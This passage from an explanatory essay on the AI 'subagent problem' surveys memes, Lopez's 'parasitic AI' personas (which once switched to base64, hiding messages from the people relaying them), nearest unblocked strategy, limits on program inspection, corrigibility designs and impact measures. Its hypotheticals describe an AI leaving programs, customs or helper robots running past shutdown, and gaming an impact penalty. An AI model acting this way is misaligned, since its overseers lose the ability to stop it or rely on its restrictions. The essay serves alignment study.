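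At an event in Paris in 2012, Sperber proposed a truce with Dennett under which "meme" would simply mean an attractor. *Daniel Dennett: How Darwinian is Cultural Evolution?* (2013), a post on a blog about memetics, rejects the offer. It describes culture as a landscape where height represents success at spreading, memes move around, and attractors are the peaks. This is a fair objection to using "meme" to mean an attractor, but it doesn't address Sperber's doubt about copying.

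Dennett's better answer is that inheritance needs neither exact copies nor a single parent. A child may hear a new word from three people before learning it. The child's version then depends on all three, and if their pronunciation has shifted, the child's will shift too. Words are a strong case for Dennett because a child's expectations alone would not produce the sound "dog", so the information has to come from other speakers. Ghost stories are a better case for Sperber. Most ideas probably depend on both what people hear from others and what they already expect.

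The balance between copying and reconstruction affects what an AI could do with a meme. If people copied an idea faithfully, the AI could design it in detail and expect the details to survive. If they reconstructed it, they would replace the details with whatever they already tended to think, and the AI would have to find an existing attractor that served its purpose.

### Godfrey-Smith's warning

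Godfrey-Smith accepts that culture can evolve in a Darwinian way. If somebody plays a turntable as a musical instrument and others take it up, he is willing to call the original performance something close to a parent of theirs. But he distrusts talk of agents. *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013) quotes him describing two kinds of story with a special hold on people. In one, a large and benevolent agent intends everything for the best. In the other, which he calls paranoid, hidden and often small agents work against people's interests. He puts demons, Freud's id, selfish genes and selfish memes in the paranoid group.

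Dennett objected that Godfrey-Smith's book gives no examples of biologists misled by talk of evolution as a contest between agents, and that it uses the same language to explain its own best ideas. Godfrey-Smith replied that he objected only to such talk, not to the ideas of selection or adaptation. Veit agrees with Dennett that the book needed examples, but he shares Godfrey-Smith's distrust of this language because he thinks people see agents far too readily. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, adults watched a short animation of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box, and they attributed intentions to the shapes. An observer's strong impression that a meme has intentions is therefore weak evidence that it does.

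Godfrey-Smith prefers to ask more plainly what will happen to a certain variant if it appears in a given kind of population, and that question is enough for many memes.

### A chain letter and a spam filter

Suppose 1,000 copies of a chain letter are circulating by email, and each leads to an average of 1.2 copies in the next round. Somebody then adds a threat of bad luck and sends out 10 copies of the new version, each of which leads to an average of 1.5. After round 30, email companies start filtering out threats, and the average for the threatening version drops to 0.9.

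| Round | Copies of the plain version | Copies with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 6,200 | 580 |
| 20 | 38,300 | 33,300 |
| 30 (filter begins) | 237,000 | 1,920,000 |
| 38 | 1,020,000 | 825,000 |

A single letter fails the adaptation test because its wording stays the same whatever the filter does. The population of letters does better, since the threatening version lost its lead within eight rounds once the threat stopped helping the letter spread. This is somewhat like the mouse changing direction when the experimenters changed the ice.

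But the population changed only after many copies had failed, and only because the version without the threat was still around. If that version had died out, the population would not have changed until somebody wrote it again. A planner could have dropped the threat as soon as the email companies announced the filter. A reader might do that, but then the foresight belongs to the reader. If being changed by selection made a population an agent, then populations of garden weeds, flu viruses and jokes would be agents too.

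A meme's boundaries are harder to draw than those of the thousand programs, which at least ran on particular computers. It isn't clear whether the two versions of the letter are one meme, or whether a translation or parody would count as the same meme. An inspector who had to remove the letter from circulation would need to decide whether to remove a newspaper article that quoted it in full as a warning.

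### A custom that preserves an archive

An AI could use a meme even if the meme is not an agent. Suppose the weather-record AI, instead of hiring anybody, starts a custom before Friday in which every family keeps the full weather readings from the day each member was born and gives copies to relatives. If the custom spreads, the families will together preserve a hundred years of records, because nearly every day of the past century is the birth date of somebody alive.

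The custom is about birthdays and doesn't mention an archive. No family is trying to preserve a century of weather readings, and if an inspector asked a family what they were doing, they would honestly say the readings were a keepsake. After Friday, the only system that ever represented the larger goal is off.

Okasha describes a similar difference between what triggers a behaviour and how it helps the organism. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to light, which probably helps them avoid predators. Natural selection can favour this response without the plankton knowing about predators, just as the AI can exploit families' sentiment without the families knowing about the archive.

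The four tests for subordination are little help here. The AI created the custom and relied on people to follow it, but it doesn't control the families or share a goal with them. The families are agents, but each pursues its own modest project. The custom fails the adaptation test, and no part of the arrangement makes plans. A direct restriction that covered this case would also have to cover every idea the AI mentions to anyone, since people might act on any of them.

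The custom is unreliable for the AI's purposes. If the readings for one day in 1951 disappeared, no family would look for them, whereas the thousand programs would replace a missing file. Selection also favours versions of the custom that spread, whether or not they preserve data. A rhyme about being born in a storm is easier to pass on than a table of air pressures, so after some years the families might be exchanging only rhymes, and by then the AI could not correct them.

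### Personas that users pass on

In a real case from 2025, something like a meme passed through both people and AI models. *The rise of parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot users who reported that their AI had "awakened" as a particular persona. Many then began to post on its behalf. They published long manifestos about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, campaigned for AI rights, and founded online communities. They also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", stored descriptions meant to let one particular persona continue elsewhere. Users often moved a persona to another company's model, and the chatbot often seemed to have suggested this.

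Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, then a popular model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Lopez mainly suspects that an update to the model in late March caused the rise. The activity slowed in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

Lopez collected the cases by reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, without AI assistance in case it distorted the results. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guesses that the true number is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The sample leaves out people who kept their conversations private, and there was no comparison group. Lopez found few full transcripts, so the posts seldom show whether the user or the chatbot first brought up an idea. One commenter said the claim that most cases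 are parasitic was deeply unsupported and asked for data. Another objected to calling AIs parasites. Lopez replied to the second commenter, accepting that readers might not find the harm adequately demonstrated and hoping to do more research on it.

Independent evidence is scarce. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes a search through Reddit accounts in nearly the same words as Lopez's post, so it is probably the same search. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) disputes two of the post's claims but says that nobody else has examined such material in comparable depth.

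The posts show that text can lead people and models to produce more text like it. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half of them brought out the relevant kind of persona. It is much less clear whether anything in this process has a purpose. The best evidence of a purpose is that users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, which Lopez thinks might reveal what the AIs want. In one exchange, two personas also switched to base64, a standard text encoding that would have made their messages unreadable to most of the people passing them on.

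Sperber's objection applies to the shared themes. Anthropic's Claude models had also drifted towards spiritual talk in long conversations, and a commenter pointed out that their training data probably ended before the first known spiral posts from GPT-4o. If so, the models arrived at the themes separately. Models that learned from similar text may share an attractor, and a seed may trigger a tendency the model already has rather than give it instructions to follow. Many users also wanted to awaken a persona and show it off, and the few personas that opposed the spiral ideas seemed to be echoing users who did. Lopez thinks it most likely that the spreading mostly emerged without a plan, through personas that mostly meant no harm.

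*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by Raymond Douglas, argues that the pattern of text is what spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms its users, so an inspector would learn little by questioning it. Douglas predicts that patterns will come to differ according to how they spread. A pattern that spreads through long private relationships should do the user little damage, because it depends on the user coming back. One that spreads through the training data of future models could do more, because it no longer depends on the user once its text is online. Douglas said that if the personas all still looked alike by late 2026, this would be evidence against strong selection.

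A later post, *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI*, proposes extending the word "parasitic" to any AI that uses people to pursue a machine's goals. It compares these people to ants that a fungus steers to a good height for releasing its spores, and says it matters little to the ant whether the fungus is conscious. Someone trying to save the ants would care whether the fungus can plan, though, because a fungus that plans might respond to a countermeasure before it took effect.

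People can keep these personas going without sharing their aims or even approving of them. Lopez recommends that AI companies remove the spiral material from their training data. But after decoding the base64 messages and finding that they called for non-violence, Lopez began archiving encrypted spores as a gesture of goodwill and invited users to send in more.

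## Why an imperfect definition fails as a prohibition

Every test for agency or subordination gets some of the hard cases wrong, but so do many useful rules. A park can ban vehicles without deciding whether a skateboard is one, because few visitors search for the fastest machine the ban doesn't cover. Armstrong thought a ban on subagents was different, and *The subagent problem is really hard* concludes that nobody can restrict subagents directly without being able to define them properly.

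He didn't spell out the steps, but the argument seems to be this:

1. A direct restriction needs a test that sorts everything the AI might bring about into what it may create and what it may not.
2. The AI looks for the best plan that the test allows.
3. If the test misses something that can do a subagent's work, a plan that uses it will be among the best.
4. If somebody widens the test until it misses nothing, it also forbids hiring people, writing programs and talking to anyone.

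If all four are true, a direct restriction needs a definition that covers everything that can do a subagent's work and little else.

### The best plan outside the rule

Armstrong returned to the problem early in 2016 and wrote that an imperfect definition is "simply an excuse" for an AI to build a subagent just outside its limits. His example is a rule written without the word "subagent". The owners require that the AI have little influence on the world after it stops running. The AI then has a reason to create powerful subagents that undo their earlier work if anyone destroys the AI. The weather AI's programs could take over every storage company in the country, as long as they were ready to give them back. The AI would be obeying the rule, but the rule wouldn't limit its subagents while the AI was running.

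Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the general problem "nearest unblocked strategy." An article of that name on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes an AI that ranks a plan X highest. If its designers add a penalty P that they think excludes everything like X, the AI may next choose X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger P.

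The table shows how this might go for the weather AI before Friday. The percentages are only for illustration.

| Best plan still available | Chance that the records survive a year | Rule that the owners then add |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that adapt to new obstacles | 99% | No adaptive programs |
| Programs with a long list of fixed responses | 97% | No programs that run after Friday |
| A storage firm, paid in advance | 95% | No contracts that outlast Friday |
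| A public page where collectors will find the records | 80% | No publishing |
| Nothing | 10% | |

The first three rules together lower the AI's chance of success from 99% to 80%. Only the fourth has much effect, and once it is added, the AI can't leave a program running, sign a lasting contract or publish anything.

Armstrong notes in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that behaviour people want to ban probably scored well by the AI's standards, so similar behaviour is likely to score well too.

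Owners could keep adding rules whenever they found a gap. *Nearest unblocked strategy* grants that this might work with an AI that kept checking new kinds of plans with its users, didn't deceive them and let them edit its goals, but advises against relying on this approach. It also wouldn't help the weather AI's owners if they found the gap on Saturday, because the AI would already be off and changing its rules wouldn't affect the programs.

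The article lists three conditions under which the problem is foreseeable. First, the AI must be searching for plans by their results or a similar criterion. Second, it must be working in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the alternatives. If an AI playing noughts and crosses avoids the centre square, we can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to it. But if designers forbid an AI to make people happy with heroin, some other drug will probably do nearly the same thing. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because the rules define exactly which positions count as a win.

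A ban on subagents seems to meet all three. The thousand programs, the hired technician and the birthday custom are alternatives to one another, and nobody has a complete list. The article also suggests why a definition is so hard to find. "Poisonous" is a single word, but it covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. "Subagent" may be similar, and people may use it easily because they already know what they are worried about.

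Human laws have the same problem. According to the article, when a government bans a profitable practice, people who expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law often switch to something that barely complies. For example, a firm that must give its employees sick pay may start calling them contractors. But the government is still there the following year and can change the law.

### Applying a definition to a program

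Even with a perfect definition, an inspector would need a procedure for deciding whether a particular program meets it before the program runs. There are mathematical limits on what any such procedure can do.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice published a much more general theorem in 1953. If a question is about what a program does, and the answer isn't the same for all programs, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

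To see why, suppose an inspector had a procedure that could always tell whether a program would ever restore a missing weather record. For any program P, the inspector could write a new program that runs P in isolation and restores a record once P stops. The new program restores a record exactly when P stops, so the inspector could use the procedure to find out whether P stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program.

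Whether something is a subagent depends partly on what it would do, so the theorem applies to that part of any definition, but not to questions about origin, such as which AI wrote the program.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result about agents that somebody may have tampered with. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, which includes shutting down when asked. Nayebi shows that no procedure can tell, for every agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Turing's result. For example, an altered agent could run some program P and disable its off switch as soon as P stops, so telling whether it will ever violate corrigibility would require telling whether P ever stops.

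The question becomes answerable if the inspector asks only what the agent will do within a fixed number of steps, because in principle they could check every possible course of events. Nayebi claims that a randomized procedure can answer the question in a reasonable time. If the procedure relies on sampling, though, it can't establish that the chance of a violation is exactly zero, which is how Nayebi defines safety here. An agent could toss a hundred coins and misbehave only if they all came up heads, and test runs would almost certainly never reveal it.

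A limit on the number of steps also creates a loophole. If the weather AI knew that inspectors examined only the first million steps, it could write a program that did nothing until step 1,000,001.

These results rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't rule out one that approves some programs and rejects any it can't settle. Nayebi suggests that overseers limit the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives, detection and response instead of relying on proof.

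### Respecting the purpose of the rule

The argument assumes that the AI treats the rule as an obstacle. A decent employee whose manager has forbidden new hires understands what the instruction is for, and so does not pay a friend to do the work instead. An AI that understood and respected the purpose of a ban on subagents would not look for gaps in it, so a rough definition might be good enough.

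AI systems seem to vary in how hard they search for such gaps. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not fully use their abilities even on assigned tasks, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation.

The best reply on Armstrong's behalf is that an AI like the decent employee hardly needs the definition, because its owners could tell it that the task should end on Friday. Examples of subagents would still help it, as they would help a new employee. But a ban is most useful when the owners are unsure about the AI's motives, and then they can't assume that it will read the rule in good faith.

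Corrigibility might provide the right motive if it extended to whatever the AI builds. Soares and colleagues made this one of their conditions for corrigibility, but the designs they examined did not meet it. Armstrong points out in *The subagent problem is really hard* that a corrigible agent may accept new goals when it receives them, yet have no motive beforehand to build subagents that would obey them.

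In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Holtman claims to meet all the conditions from Soares and colleagues. He simulated an AI that runs a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If people press a button to end petrol production, the AI loses 2 points for each petrol car it makes afterwards. Without a correction, the AI makes fewer cars so that it can lobby for the button to be pressed later. When Holtman adds a correction similar to the one from Soares and colleagues, the AI stops lobbying.

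Holtman then lets the AI build a second assembly line for petrol cars, which a subagent controls. It can build a line that obeys a stop signal or, at the same cost, one that ignores it. With only the correction, the AI is indifferent between them. He therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation where an AI following the post-press rules could not reach a minimum score. In each step after the press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points by making ten petrol cars, while the main line would earn only 10 points from electric cars. This would trigger the penalty, so the AI builds the line that obeys.

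He also tried applying only 90% of the correction, without the penalty. That version built the stoppable line too, but it started lobbying again.

The penalty stops working if the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The AI's score counts only finished cars, so an engine line that nobody can stop does not lower its score. Holtman considers penalising the AI for any unstoppable subagent it has created, but notes that designers would need to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible, so Armstrong's problem recurs in the AI's utility function.

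"Stopped" is hard to define. Holtman imagines that the AI starts and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which the AI puts in its cars. After somebody presses the button, the AI will probably end the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club, and whether it must stop the members if they want to start another club with their own money.

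In his proofs, Holtman assumes that advanced AIs will want to be able to stop their subagents anyway. An AI that is unsure of its later goals should prefer helpers it can redirect. This is reasonable for an AI that expects to keep running, but much less convincing for the weather AI, which expects to be switched off by the weekend and to have no new instructions to give after that.

Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate scores, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task counts for so little that no gain on it can justify a serious failure on the others. For example, if waiting for approval earned 10 points and acting without it lost 10, a task worth at most 1 point could never make up the difference. In the construction example from Soares and colleagues, by contrast, one extra point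 was enough to decide the choice.

To cover subagents, Nayebi includes a "spawn" action, which starts a new process from a given program or prompt. The process inherits all five scores, so the agent's subagents are corrigible as long as it creates them by spawning. But if the agent writes a file that starts a program when a colleague opens it a week later, anyone applying the model to a real system would have to decide whether writing the file was a spawn action. That is much the same as deciding whether the program is a subagent. The agent's other scores might still help, because it has to wait for approval before writing the file.

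Approval and off switches also depend on what the humans know. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and shows that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and protects users from harm. In Nayebi's restatement, one requirement is vigilance, which means that the human must choose to switch the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that stopping it is better than letting it act. Owners who don't know about the weather AI's programs could meet this requirement for the AI and still leave the programs running.

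Some later writers want corrigibility to be more active than this. Their ideal AI regards itself as a possibly faulty tool and helps its owners find and fix its mistakes. If its owners told it to copy itself to finish a job sooner, it would first make sure they understood the risks, and then test each copy. It would also have good reason to tell them about the technician and the student, whether or not either is a subagent, because anything it has started might be a mistake. This avoids the need for a definition better than any of the formal designs does. But it relies on training that produces exactly this motive, rather than one that leads to the same behavior only for a time.

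### Rules that forbid too much

A test doesn't have to be exact if it errs in only one direction. Yudkowsky suggested a test of this kind in 2008 for a different problem. He worried that an AI might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were themselves people, and then kill them by deleting them. Since nobody can say exactly what a person is, he suggested looking for a "nonperson predicate", which would approve only programs that are definitely not people, but might also reject many programs that aren't people.

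A similar rule would let an AI create only things that are definitely not subagents. Rice's theorem would not prevent the inspector from enforcing this rule, because the inspector could reject any doubtful program. For example, the inspector might approve only programs that stop within a second and have no access to a network.

An AI can do most jobs without simulating anybody in detail, but very few without asking someone for something or leaving a program running. An overly broad ban on subagents would therefore prevent an AI from managing a company, though one that only sorts old records into folders could still do its job. This makes Armstrong's argument much stronger for general-purpose AIs than for those with a narrow job, whose owners may lose little by forbidding too much.

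The rule must also never approve a subagent. This is easier for programs than for ideas. The birthday custom began with a suggestion to some families, and an inspector who had never thought of the custom would probably have approved the suggestion as definitely harmless.

Readers of Armstrong's 2015 post proposed narrower bans. One observed that subagents without superhuman intelligence are much less dangerous once their controller has gone. Armstrong replied that a restricted AI would do best to create a superintelligent AI with the same motives and no restrictions. A reader then suggested that banning new superintelligences would be easier than banning all subagents. Armstrong couldn't see how to do this through the AI's motives and thought physical restrictions were more likely to work.

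One advantage of physical restrictions is that training a very capable model takes a great deal of computing power, which is easier to detect than a motive. But such restrictions would still permit the thousand weather programs, because none of them needs to be very capable. The restrictions could prevent some of the worst outcomes, but they would not make the off switch more effective.

Another possibility is to list what the AI may do instead of what it may not. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends this in general, and in 2016 Armstrong suggested that an AI limited to a specific set of outputs might be unable to create subagents.

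Suppose the weather AI could only publish one of ten standard forecasts each day. In a year it could send at most 365 × log₂10, or about 1,212 bits, roughly the size of one text message. It would have great difficulty building anything with that, but it would also be useless for looking after an archive. People would still act on its forecasts. If it predicted a flood, volunteers might carry the old paper records to a safer building, and getting them to do so may have been the AI's goal.

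Requiring an AI to ask for permission before it delegates doesn't remove the need for a definition, because the AI must still be able to recognise delegation. No definition is needed if the AI has to ask before every action, as Nayebi's agent does, but then a person has to answer every request. If an AI took 10,000 actions a day and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the checking would take about 83 hours a day.

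The checkers would also have to understand what they were approving. A request to put the weather records on a public page looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that a student copies new datasets every Sunday.

Developers already offer ways to avoid repeated requests for consent. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* explains how to give a model standing consent to divide its work among parallel subagents for a whole session. With the mode off, the model needs consent for each request. Standing consent makes sense for someone who wants a large programming job done by evening, but it means that nobody considers each new subagent before it starts.

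### Subagents that the software declares

Developers already restrict subagents when a model starts them through a declared interface. Anthropic, for example, limits how many levels of subagents Claude Code can have. OpenAI (2026) has a test version of a similar feature that lets its model GPT-6.1 Sol delegate work to subagents within a single request.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, also limited subagents in their experiments. They allowed at most four agents and did not let subagents start their own, partly to keep agents from multiplying without limit. They compared a model working alone with four methods of dividing the work. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 77% alone and between 69% and 75% with subagents. On a set of everyday tasks, it scored 62 alone and between 63 and 74 with subagents. Allowing more agents or more levels did not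 reliably improve results.

This counts a little against Armstrong's claim that creating subagents is almost always a good idea, since delegation has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits on some tasks. But the advantage Armstrong had in mind was that a subagent could escape a restriction, and these tasks had no restriction to escape.

Developers can also limit what subagents may do. According to Anthropic, each built-in subagent in Claude Code inherits the permission rules of the conversation that started it, and most have a restricted set of tools. If those rules forbid a model to delete files, it can't get around them by starting one of these subagents. For subagents started through the interface, inheritance therefore closes the loophole that worried Armstrong.

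The same idea could apply to more than declared subagents. If an operating system gave every program the limits of whatever started it, it would restrict subagents without anyone having to decide which programs were agents. A script that the weather AI wrote and ran would have the AI's own limits, however simple or complex it was. But this would work only as far as the operating system's control extended. A technician who received an email from the AI wouldn't inherit its limits, and neither would another company's model.

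Written rules for models can cover more, because a model may be able to apply them to cases that nobody listed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to follow a defined chain of command when their goals conflict, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement. It allows for extra guidelines on specific matters, such as tool use, but its central aim is for Claude to be a good and wise agent.

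A model that took such rules seriously could apply them to a contractor, a script or a forged email, none of which goes through the subagent interface. In that respect, the rules are more like instructions to a decent employee than a definition. But like those instructions, they work only if they are followed.

Public evidence about that is limited. OpenAI stated in the 2025 version of the *Model Spec* that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI's published compliance tests cover only text conversations, and it measures behaviour in agentic settings internally. Delegation happens mostly in agentic settings, so outsiders learn little from those tests about how a model treats the things it sets running.

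The rules also apply only to the models that a company trains to follow them. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline production models. If the weather AI passed its task to an older model that anyone can download, or to a short program with no language ability, the helper would not have been trained to follow a chain of command.

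## Limiting influence instead of forbidding subagents

Instead of banning subagents, Armstrong proposed limiting how much an AI can affect the world, whether it acts directly or through something it sets going. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, he accepts that such methods neither stop an AI from creating subagents nor make it destroy them. They aim to make a subagent no freer than its maker, because a subagent that nobody has trained to follow rules is less worrying if it can't change very much.

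*Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) sorts safeguards by whether they rule out a subagent's existence, creation, influence or independence. To rule out independence, an AI would keep its subagents' goals the same as its own, so if its goal were to die, its subagents would die too. Armstrong admitted that nobody had a well-defined goal of that kind.

Limiting an AI's influence gives its owners less control than banning subagents would. The thousand programs that keep weather records online change little else, so the limit might not prevent them from running after the owners switch off the AI. The owners would have to accept being unable to stop a task that did no great harm. That is a good trade-off if they mainly fear that the AI will take over every storage company in the country.

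### The most important part of the world

Armstrong first used influence to find agents. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, he proposed taking a slice of space-time (everything in the world at about one moment) and looking for whatever in it would be most valuable to know about or change. If somebody has just switched on a superintelligent AI, that fact is more informative about the future than any other fact about that moment.

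Value has to be defined relative to someone, so Armstrong imagined an observer whose only aim is to gather resources. The observer studies the slice but cannot act, except to send a short message to an active copy of itself. Nearly every other powerful agent would compete for the same resources, so the observer would almost certainly mention any that existed. In another version, the observer can flip a few bits of the slice, and its choice of bits shows where the agent is.

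Creating a subagent should leave a recognisable pattern in where importance is located. Suppose an AI in Oslo builds a powerful helper in Lagos on a Wednesday. Most of the importance is in Oslo until then, after which it falls there and rises in Lagos. This shift suggests that the AI created something, whereas a fall in Oslo alone might mean only that the AI had failed. Learning about both systems is also worth less than their separate values would indicate, because anyone who finds the helper can guess that something powerful built it.

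An AI restricted by this definition might try to hide. It could take the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, compute a cryptographic hash from them (a number that changes completely if any part of the input changes), and act on the result. Every atom would then be very important, because it would affect what the AI did next. Armstrong answered that the atoms matter only because the AI is there, and that their exact positions would make little difference in an imagined world without it.

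An observer who doesn't already know which thing to remove could try removing each candidate in turn. Removing the AI would make the atoms stop mattering, but removing any one atom would leave the AI as important as before. For an AI that had spread its importance over many independent subagents, Armstrong suggested looking for an earlier time when the importance was all in one place. He thought an AI with a large impact would find it hard to disguise the moment of its creation, because so much of the future depends on that moment.

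When one reader asked how anyone could turn this into a working detector, the only reply was that the concept was very preliminary. The definition picks out powerful things rather than agents, but this matters less here than it did for finding human helpers, because a limit on influence would apply to powerful things whether or not they are agents.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to stop an AI from becoming so important in the first place. They give it the utility function

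U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R is an impact penalty, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty needs a baseline, a state of the world with which to compare the actual one. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, they would send the starting signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

Every action moves atoms about, so they need a description of the world that ignores trivial differences. They propose a list of millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". If V is a complete set of answers and X means that the AI came on, the penalty is the largest difference, over all sets of answers, between two probabilities:

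R = max |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

The AI works out these probabilities itself, so only effects that it can predict count. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the apricots in it sway the vote that decides a very close election. The election result matters a great deal, but the AI could not have foreseen it, so the breakfast counts as low impact.

Subagents need no special treatment under this penalty. If the weather AI's programs took over the storage companies, share prices would change in a predictable way, and R would rise just as if the AI had taken over the companies itself. The AI could build as many programs as it liked without raising R, as long as they didn't change the answers.

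Armstrong thought another of his and Levinstein's measures was the most promising for subagents. It depends on how hard it would be, decades later, to tell whether the AI had ever run. If no record remains of somebody who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine giving an ideal reasoner a growing random sample of all the data about the world after perhaps fifty years, until the evidence favours one answer by ten to one. If the AI had run and reorganised the world, a tiny sample would be enough to reveal this. A surviving subagent would also be evidence that the AI had run, so the AI would have a reason to remove it.

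The surviving weather records would also be a trace. A penalty strong enough to remove the programs might also remove the archive they were protecting, leaving the AI unable to do anything useful. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a machine picks one at random if the AI is never turned on. The penalty compares only worlds in which the chosen stock beats all the others. Such worlds are possible without the AI because a random pick succeeds one time in a thousand. The AI may make success much more likely, but the world must otherwise look as it would after a lucky guess.

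The weight μ is hard to set. Designers could begin with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI starts work. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step might turn an idle AI into a dangerous one, with no safe setting in between.

They also admit that an extremely powerful AI could control the world and still set every answer to whatever value the comparison required. They hope the penalty would take effect earlier, while the AI was still gaining power. Armstrong similarly wrote in 2015 that any remaining subagents would be an unwelcome risk if a definition of influence had gaps. Both worries are reasons to penalise the AI's power directly.

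### Penalising what an AI becomes able to do

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an AI's power by how well it could achieve goals other than its own. Gaining control of a factory makes many goals easier, and breaking the machines makes many goals harder. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of auxiliary rewards besides its main reward, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

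Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total amount of auxiliary reward *i* that the AI could expect if it took that action and from then on pursued only that reward. The AI's score for each action is its main reward minus

λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the weather AI is considering buying a storage firm, and its designers have given it three auxiliary rewards, for storing photographs, earning money and forecasting rain. If it does nothing, it could achieve scores of 10, 20 and 30 on these. If it buys the firm, it could achieve 40, 20 and 24. The sizes of the changes add up to 36. Dividing by the original total of 60 gives 0.6, so with λ at 0.5 the AI loses 0.3 points for the purchase.

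The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people value. Turner and his co-authors generated them at random in five small simulated grids, and as few as five rewards were enough to discourage side effects. With a planner that could look several steps ahead, the method passed all five tests. In one, the AI had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. In another, it had to leave its off switch alone.

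A version that penalised only losses of ability failed the off-switch test. An AI that is about to shut down will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counts as a gain in ability, which this version did not penalise. The penalty therefore has to cover gains as well, and subagents are most useful for avoiding the penalty on gains.

### A red button and a blue button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) is Armstrong's fullest account of how they do so. In its main example, an AI controls a robot on a grid. The AI earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot reaches a blue button, but rewards lose value with each move. If each move multiplies the value by 0.9 (a figure chosen here for illustration), reaching the button after 9 moves is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

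A red button provides the only auxiliary reward, which is also 1 for the first visit by any robot. It stands for power that the owners don't want the AI to acquire. The robot starts 8 moves away from it, so the value it could attain there is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Armstrong uses the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the AI had never done anything. The robot would then still be at its starting point, so the baseline value stays at 0.43 throughout. If the penalty counts only gains in power, it is

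max(0, 0.9ᵈ − 0.9⁸)

where *d* is the robot's current distance from the red button.

The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. One move from the red button, the robot could attain 0.9, so the penalty there is 0.47. If the penalty has a large weight, the robot has to stay at least 8 moves away from the red button, and the only route that does so takes 28 moves around the grid. A one-way door just before the blue button prevents the robot from going back to the red one, so the robot incurs no penalty when it arrives.

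The parts of a second robot lie next to the starting point. The AI can assemble it and send it down the short corridor, which takes 9 moves:

| Plan | Moves until a robot reaches the blue button | Reward at a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's robot takes the winding route | 28 | 0.052 |
| The AI builds a subagent in 5 moves | 14 | 0.229 |
| The AI builds a subagent in 18 moves | 27 | 0.058 |
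| The AI builds a subagent in 19 moves | 28 | 0.052 |
| The AI builds a subagent in 25 moves | 34 | 0.028 |

Building the subagent benefits the AI as long as it takes fewer than 19 moves and incurs no penalty. Without the one-way door, the AI has an even stronger reason to build it, because the last part of the winding route then brings a penalty too, while the subagent still avoids one.

When the second robot passes the red button, it could press the button in one move. But the penalty depends on what the AI could achieve, and the AI's own robot is still 8 moves away. The AI's attainable value is 0.43, as before, so the penalty is zero.

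The AI also has to avoid a penalty while it builds the second robot, so it assembles the robot without legs, finalizes its program, and only then adds the legs. The program keeps the robot still until it sees that the AI is not pursuing the red button. The measure calculates attainable value as if the AI would drop its task and go for the red button as efficiently as possible. In that case the second robot would stand still, so it doesn't affect the calculation. In reality the AI never goes for the red button, so the second robot sets off.

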